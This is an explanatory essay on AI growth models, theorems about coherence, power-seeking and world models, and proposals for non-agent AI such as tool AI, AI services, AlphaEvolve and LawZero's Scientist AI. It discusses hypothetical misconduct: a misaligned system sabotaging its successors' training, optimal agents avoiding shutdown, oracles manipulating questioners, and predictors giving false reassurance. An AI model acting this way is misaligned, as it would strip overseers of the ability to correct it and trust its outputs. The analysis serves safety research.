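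One way around this constraint would be to learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict full-scale results, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-scale test. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but a growing one could. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company that gave different teams random amounts of computing and research labour. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

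### Before research is fully automated

In the simple equation, researchers are interchangeable, so enough mediocre ones can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides AI progress into efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it can already perform, and capability, which determines what share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI work is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

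Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07, which he gets by dividing an annual growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate in research staff of 0.86. He measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before, and arrives at returns of 3.45 for capability.

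When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. As he notes, that figure is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two parts in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85 percent of those where it was in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and a severe shortage of it could prevent an explosion in all of these cases.

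Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with an index of benchmark scores on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. With r at about 1, research productivity has to double whenever software efficiency doubles for the acceleration to sustain itself. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point would have to make research roughly 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that comes to 9 percent a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which suggests that AI was below the 15 percent threshold on average over that period. But later models seem to add more per point than earlier ones did, so the recent figure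 could be higher than the average.

### How short can the loop get?

Taken literally, the equation for r > 1 implies that software efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the assumption that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

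Suppose that ability grows each year by its own square, starting from 1. If the growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four, but it never becomes infinite. Ord proves that infinite growth by a fixed date requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. He thinks growth would more likely speed up as machines took over the work, settle at a very fast but steady rate, and then level off near a ceiling.

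This matters for the five-week projection. If nine doublings take 17 months, and each is shorter than the last, the ninth takes about sixteen days. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, so developers would have to shorten training drastically or keep improving a model they have already trained. Forethought considers drastically shorter training plausible, because more efficient algorithms also make training runs shorter. No one has shown that either method works at anything like that pace, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the two methods can go.

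### Labour without goals

Ord also points out that when the variable in these models is efficiency, they describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A million copies of a system may do a million times as much work without understanding anything that one copy doesn't. Efficiency gains can also help train smarter systems, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth.

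Even rapid improvement in AI research may not carry over to other skills. Cunningham and colleagues model a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms but not at most other useful work. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because a machine can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a business plan is wise. The narrow acceleration could also be brief, because progress stalls once the parts of the process that AI can't improve use most of the computing.

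None of the equations has a variable for an AI system's goals. AI appears as an amount of research labour, or as the share of tasks it can do, so many separate programs could produce the same growth curve as a single general agent. The growth models take automation as given, so they don't depend on whether full automation requires goal-oriented systems, as MIRI would argue it does.

Chan and colleagues therefore need separate arguments when they warn that people could lose control. They argue that people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice problems and less expertise to fix them, and that a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors. Ord likewise warns that a single misaligned system could corrupt every later one, but the value of r has no bearing on whether any system would attempt this.

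## Theorems about capable agents, coherence and power

Whether an AI system would sabotage its successors or resist shutdown depends on its goals, which the growth models leave out. People worried about AI have used some theorems about agents and their goals to argue that any sufficiently capable system will pursue goals and seek power. These theorems describe ideal agents in simplified worlds, so it is unclear how far they apply to the systems companies train.

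### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. A trader sells it a banana for the apple and a dollar, then a cherry for the banana and a dollar, then the original apple for the cherry and a dollar. The agent now has its apple back and $7, and after two more rounds it has $1.

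Philosophers call this a money pump. No set of scores for the fruit could describe these preferences, because the apple would have to score higher than the cherry, the cherry higher than the banana, and the banana higher than the apple.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this simple version. If it knows that the trader will make these three offers, it can see that buying the cherry will leave it with the apple, which it likes less than the banana. So it buys the banana, refuses the cherry, and keeps $9. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents that know every offer in advance.

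Coherence arguments turn the example into a general claim about AI. A utility function gives each outcome a score, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Proponents argue that an agent that doesn't do this will sometimes choose a "dominated" strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They expect a sufficiently advanced AI to avoid such mistakes, and conclude that it will maximise expected utility. They often add that it will therefore look goal-directed, gather resources and resist shutdown.

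### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that maximising expected utility is a much weaker condition than it sounds. A robot whose motors twitch at random perfectly maximises a utility function that gives a point for whatever the robot actually does at each moment and nothing for any alternative. Yet the robot isn't trying to do anything and has no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Any behaviour can be described this way because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other.

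The trick makes even the fruit buyer's choices coherent, because a buyer that values swapping as well as fruit has spent its $3 on three trades it enjoyed.

Shah's construction works because the scores depend on everything the agent does, as well as on how things turn out. The theorem in *a simple toy coherence theorem* avoids the problem by rewarding only the final state of the world. If we could also choose the rewards for earlier steps freely, any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, would be optimal for some set of rewards, because we could reward each of its actions so heavily that nothing later mattered.

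Developers usually train systems by scoring their results, so a system that twitches at random or runs in circles would do badly. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to pursue outcomes to some degree, and Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents. But the argument depends on how developers train systems and what people want from AI, not on any theorem about utility.

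### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, makes a more basic complaint. He checked the theorems that people cite and found that none has the conclusion that coherence arguments need.

The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's preferences fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

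- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

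This theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Other cited results concern guaranteed losses, but they either restrict only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pumps are supposed to show that agents who violate an axiom can lose money for nothing. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on assumptions that may be false, and he focuses on the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but it still has no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

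A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against any of its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar poorer.

The agent can prevent this by following a rule that it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After it gives up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from its later choices.

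The rule doesn't help the fruit buyer, whose preferences are circular. But the most careful money pumps for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. Thornley's argument therefore establishes that an agent can be hard to exploit without maximising expected utility. It can't settle whether training tends to produce such agents.

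### Weakly goal-directed machines

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. She thinks coherence arguments identify a real pressure towards goals, even if coherence doesn't logically require them, because an agent that notices it is wasting money has a reason to change itself.

A year later, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, stressed that nobody knows how strong this pressure is or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. An agent's attempt to repair its own incoherence can also fail. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and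 pears to apples, which is just as incoherent as before. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but she doesn't know.

Grace also points out that no physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems fall on a spectrum, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also opens and closes the windows, to one that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that reliably help bring about some result but are even less like maximisers than people are. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of rules like "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could keep the house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do so. Unless one of its rules happened to make it revise its rules, nothing would push it to become more coherent.

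Economic pressure pushes developers towards stronger agents, because customers want AI that can work out how to reach an objective. But if a strong maximiser does damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, customers will also want something less single-minded, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace imagines an AI that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, which forecasts demand and plans strategy but doesn't invent nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains.

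This is a plausible picture of many commercial systems, but the argument for catastrophe requires only a few strong agents, and some developers may want them. Only experiments can show how coherent actual models' choices are.

### Why most rewards favour avoiding shutdown

Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally that agents with very different goals would all seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of this claim.

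Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They ask which actions are optimal for most of the ways rewards could be assigned to the states.

In a very simple case, the agent chooses once between three states (shutdown, a library and a garden) and stays in its chosen state forever. Each state's reward is an independent random draw from the same distribution, say a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in two cases out of three. The agent needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown this often, because two of the three states require staying on.

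Turner and colleagues get a similar result without probabilities, by counting rearrangements. If the rewards are 0, 5 and 10, there are six ways to assign them to the three states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. Their general theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this minimum to three-quarters for a toy world with three alternatives to shutdown. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, which has a vast number of possible end states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

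They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible rewards:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. With three such states to choose from, the figure is 3/4, so power in this sense increases with the number of options.

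The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only its final destination matters. An impatient agent can behave differently. If the library and the garden are at the end of a corridor, an agent that cares only about its next reward compares shutdown with the corridor and is equally likely to choose either.

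Even for ideal agents, the theorem mainly covers where they end up rather than how they get there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also say they don't yet understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

Trained systems differ from the ideal agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards, whereas the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They expect their main conclusions to generalise anyway, but they haven't proved it. A trained system also might not pursue the reward it was trained on.

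### From keeping options open to taking over

The agent that chooses the library over shutdown harms nobody. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. Thorstad concluded in 2026 that the theorems don't show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

For that, an agent's values would have to be badly wrong. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. Thorstad describes two errors that would be serious enough. The agent might care far too little about people losing control, or it might value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh that loss. Such errors are common when rewards are assigned at random, because a world in which people have lost everything is as likely as any other to get the highest reward.

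Thorstad doubts that language models are like this, because they understand human morality well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a powerful system would act, but it illustrates why one shouldn't treat a trained model's goals as if they were chosen at random.

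*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) discusses a different objection, from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any downside, then power is useful for any ends, but only by definition. Gallow accepts that some goals are instrumentally convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. Turner and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving which parts of an environment offer more power. They describe the further step to money or computing resources as a conjecture.

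### Agents with a chance at absolute power

Tarsney thinks the idea contains some truth and tries to state it more generally. He considers any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and an agent with randomly generated utilities. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility rather than arguing for it, since he is sceptical of the coherence arguments. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

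Suppose one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk for it. Survival fits this pattern, with some idealisation, because an agent that stays on can always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

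Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. For these, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. With ten possible outcomes, for example, an agent might have to choose between ruling one out, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and raising the chance of one to 25 percent, which leaves each of the others at about 8 percent. The better choice depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

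| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes and dislikes one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes nine | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the best case. Ranking the two options by how much power they give therefore can't predict both agents' choices.

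The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any utility function, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the prediction that agents will seek power is most useful for agents with a real chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. If future agents have many rivals of similar strength, seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want, so the prediction may be little help in working out what they will do. An intelligence explosion matters to this argument because it could put one system far enough ahead for near-absolute power to be a realistic option. But the system would still have to be an agent, and Tarsney says it is not obvious that every sufficiently capable system must be one.

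An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all want the same toppings, and who are so deferential that any of them could get a different pizza just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

### What a general agent has to know

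*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from generality instead of coherence or power. It proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, regardless of how engineers built or trained it or whether its preferences are coherent.

The agent in the theorem is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For goals with sequences of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, its chance is at least 90 percent of an ideal agent's. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see all of it and get from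 any state to any other.

A world model here means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate these estimates from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals must contain an estimate within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth. For 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.75 points.

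The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 percent of the time. The agent gets a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most r times, or press it 100 times and have the door open more than r times. Its actions show which it is aiming for. If r is 20, a competent agent will aim for more than 20 openings, and if r is 95, it will aim for at most 95. As r rises, an ideal agent switches at around 70, which reveals the probability. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less precise.

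The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Given two buttons, it will press the first whether they work 90 and 80 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices were always perfect.

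They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents. These extensions bring the theorem closer to realistic systems, but an environment with 20 states is still far simpler than an office or a laboratory.

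The recovered model has to match the real environment, unlike the utility function that Shah's trick attaches to a twitching robot. This limits self-improvement. A chess program could not become a competent general agent by rewriting its own code unless it also learned how the rest of the world works. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, an agent has to learn as it goes, at whatever speed the world responds. This supports Benthall's point that a machine needs data from outside itself.

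The theorem shows that a general agent must have a world model. It doesn't show the converse, that a system with a good world model must be an agent, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue is true of good enough predictors. A program could simulate the weather accurately without trying to change it. A general agent must be both able and disposed to act in many situations. The agents in the theorem are able to, but they are given each goal from outside, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they would be disposed to do anything without one. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in that model.

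An accurate world model makes an agent easier to build because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it can be used to work out good actions for any well-defined objective without further data about the task. Some proposals for safe AI rely on a predictor that only answers questions. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a predictor to start acting by itself, but anyone who had one could connect it to a planning program and give it a goal.

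## Designs for superhuman AI that is not a general agent

A system that only predicts the world becomes an agent if somebody gives it a goal and a way to act. Whether superhuman AI would consist of general agents therefore depends partly on what people can and want to build. Several researchers have proposed systems that would do superhuman work without pursuing their own goals in the wider world. If one of these designs worked, it would show that superhuman AI doesn't have to be a general agent, but not that anyone would choose it over an agent. Many of the objections to these proposals are about that choice.

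### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His counterexample is Google Maps, which scores many routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. If the user ignores the route, the program does nothing about it, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick anyone into following its recommendation.

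For Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ only in what they do after calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, either to kill everyone or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but someone using a tool could read both and reject the first.

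He also denied that self-improvement would require an agent. Programmers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produces a better tool. The tool would not have to gather data itself. It could work with the data it had and report what further data would help.

This works better for driving routes, which the user can judge, than for drugs. Suppose a tool recommends a molecule that shrinks tumours but causes dementia twenty years later. The display protects patients only if the program has predicted the dementia and the display includes it, and no display can list every effect of a drug. Somebody has to decide which effects to include, and that brings back much of the problem of telling a machine what people care about.

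Predictions can also change what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank. One reader of Karnofsky's passage asked whether a tool should work out what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program *displays* it. A program that looked for forecasts likely to come true might favour self-fulfilling ones, even if nobody had told it to act.

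In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky classifies tool AI as a type of oracle, a machine that only answers questions. This type makes plans but doesn't modify itself.

### Why people might build agents anyway

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both economically and in learning.

The economic argument for agents over tools is that a tool has to wait for a person. A trading program that needs ten seconds of human approval will lose to one that trades in a millisecond. An autopilot that waits for approval has the same disadvantage, and so does a travel program that only lists flights, for users who would rather have the trip booked.

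The argument about learning is that a system that can act can also choose what to study, how long to think about each problem, and which databases or programs to consult, which should make it better at answering questions as well as at acting. Suppose an alarm goes off above one of 1,000 possible temperatures. Somebody who can choose which temperature to test can find the threshold in about ten tests, by halving the range each time. If the temperatures are picked at random instead, they have to wait until the two on either side of the threshold have both come up, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

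This shows that a completely passive learner is at a large disadvantage. But a system that chooses its own temperature tests is still a specialised agent, since its only aim is to find out about the alarm. Gwern's economic argument gives more reason to expect a general agent, because customers will pay for a system that handles whole errands of every kind. Events have mostly supported this argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks.

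Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore theories about how to make agents friendly, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. This is a reasonable response to the danger, but in giving it he accepts that the danger exists.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Karnofsky mostly pictured one tool with one user. In 2019 Drexler described an economy of AI tools, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task with limited resources and time, and some services develop new ones. Drexler takes general intelligence to be the ability to develop new capabilities. On his account, the whole collection of services has this ability, though no single system needs to have it.

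Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds hairline fractures in X-rays. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification, such as whether the program has to work on children. Another predicts what people would object to, such as patients' names in the training images. Others suggest designs, train several candidates and try to make them fail. The hospital picks one. The finished program reads X-rays and does nothing else. A monitoring service collects its mistakes from every hospital that uses it, and a development service can use them to train a better version.

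AI research would work the same way. One service looks for better training algorithms, another designs chips, and another writes tests. If the first finds an algorithm that halves the cost of training, developers can use it for every later service, including the next version of the service that found it. AI is then improving AI, and the growth models still apply, but no program has rewritten itself. Drexler said in a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference that a technology base is not itself an agent, and that agents are among its products.

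He argues that this could lead to an intelligence explosion because, if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. He adds that an agent that improves itself would be harder to build than a set of separate research services, because putting all the parts inside one system doesn't make any of them simpler. His argument is a strong reply to the view that recursive self-improvement requires a single machine that improves itself.

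Drexler also separates broad knowledge from broad goals. Knowledge of psychology, geophysics and engineering would help a translation system do its job better, but the system would use it to translate the text it was given, and then stop. The orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal at any level of intelligence, so a superintelligent system could have a goal as modest as translating a text.

The difficult cases are jobs that are hard to divide up. A company's forecasting, hiring and accounting could each be a service, but somebody still has to notice problems that belong to no department and keep the company on course for years. MIRI would say that a system able to do this is goal-oriented almost by definition. Drexler leaves strategic decisions to people and doubts that competition would force them to give them up. His view is plausible when the decisions are few and slow, but less so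 if rivals' machines change their plans every hour.

He thinks people can keep control without slowing progress much, because basic research could move fast with little guidance, while applications would get close attention, which they need anyway to be useful. This division seems too neat, because designing a training algorithm is basic research, but the algorithm affects what every later application is like, including any goals the application has.

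Richard Ngo, who also replied to Jebari and Lundborg, commented on Drexler's model in 2019. He was broadly sympathetic to its prediction that AI services would replace people in most difficult cognitive jobs well before a single superhuman system existed, but sceptical of many of its conclusions.

Drexler recommended that developers build broad abilities by combining focused ones. Companies have since trained language models instead, each a single large network that learns from text of every kind and can translate, program and draft contracts. They may still sell its work as separate services, but the network already has broad abilities, so turning it into a general agent takes much less work than building one out of a fracture detector and a translator.

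Drexler warns that, even under his model, advanced services would empower bad actors and could help people build dangerous agents. He hopes that a world that already had superintelligent security services could contain such agents.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind program that is close to one of Drexler's research services. The program improves other programs, and Google has used it to speed up the training of the language models it runs on.

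*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how AlphaEvolve works. A human programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Language models suggest changes to the program, and the evaluator runs the changed versions. AlphaEvolve keeps the best of the correct versions and starts the next round from them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process with natural selection. The language model supplies the mutations, and the evaluator, which usually comes from the user, determines which survive.

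Google DeepMind reported these results in 2025 and 2026:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | up to 32.5% faster |
| Assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources recovered |
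| Rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory | two days' work instead of months |
| A large model at the payments company Klarna | training speed doubled |

The first row shows why a large improvement to one part can have a small effect on the whole. If making a routine 23 percent faster saves 1 percent of the total time, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5 percent. If each improvement cut training time by 1 percent, halving it would take 69 improvements.

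So the feedback loop exists, but this gain from it was small. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips, so one system now contributes to both the software loop and the chip design loop. AlphaEvolve has also found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. In tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on 20 percent.

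None of this required an AI with wide-ranging goals. AlphaEvolve pursues a score on whatever problem somebody has given it, although Google DeepMind calls it an agent and by 2026 was calling it "general-purpose". Choosing that score can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out how to express what they wanted, because they discovered hidden constraints only when they saw AlphaEvolve's early solutions.

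AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that a specialised system can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence that specialised systems could do all of it. AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score its answers. Such a program exists for measuring the speed of a routine, but not for deciding which line of research to pursue. AlphaEvolve also depends on Gemini, a general model, so it shows that engineers can get superhuman results from a general model inside a narrow procedure, but not that they could do without the general model.

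AlphaEvolve's products are also unusually easy to check, because most of them are code that engineers can read. Bostrom warned that a powerful search might produce an agent by accident, and AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search of the kind he had in mind. But if somebody used a similar search to find better ways to train AI agents, the result might be readable code that trained a network whose goals nobody could discern.

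### Scientist AI

AlphaEvolve stays narrow because people give it narrow problems. Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to answer questions about anything without having goals.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to a system, so a completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while a program that learns only to give accurate probabilities for what is in a picture has no such preference. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they have in mind. Their proposed Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, no goals, and no actions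 except reporting probabilities.

It has two components. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

weight ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length)

The first factor is how probable the theory makes the data. The second favours simple theories by halving a theory's weight for every extra bit of length. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence discounts complex environments in the same way.

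The inference machine averages over all the theories instead of choosing one. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 1 percent chance of liver damage, while another has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 60 percent chance. The answer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 60, or about 19 percent. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would estimate 1 percent. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields.

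Several features are meant to keep the system from having goals. For given data and starting assumptions, every question has exactly one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer based on the effects it would have. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probability, which would make it safer as it became more capable. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. People can also ask it to forecast an event, such as an election, as if the forecast would not affect the result.

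Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from a language model. A language model that reads "AI will never surpass humans" learns to write similar sentences, and may pick up the habits and drives of the people who write them. Scientist AI would try to explain why somebody wrote the sentence, and would separately estimate the probability that it is true.

### LawZero's safety argument

In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a much more detailed version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets two main requirements for training. The first is to label the data so that "someone claimed X" never looks the same as "X". The second, which the paper calls consequence invariance, is never to reward the predictor for what its answers cause in the world.

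The second requirement addresses an old worry about oracles, which Gwern's essay also lists, that a machine with the goal of predicting well could make the world more predictable or manipulate people into asking easy questions. If training uses a fixed set of data, neither improves the machine's score. The requirement also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the predictor based on how well they performed after release, so a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would violate it.

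The predictor also checks its own answers by estimating the chance of a specified harm with and without each answer's release. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set proportion. For example, if release would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the odds would roughly double, and a system with a limit of a 50 percent increase would withhold the answer.

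The central theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

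The argument depends on C and R being small, which is harder to establish than the inequality. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor could cause a major disaster only by repeatedly giving false reassurance, each time in a way that fits its other statements, and very few predictors would do this by chance. They argue that C is small because training never rewards predictors for the consequences of false reassurance, so nothing in training favours the ones that give it. These arguments are sensible but do not measure C or R, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

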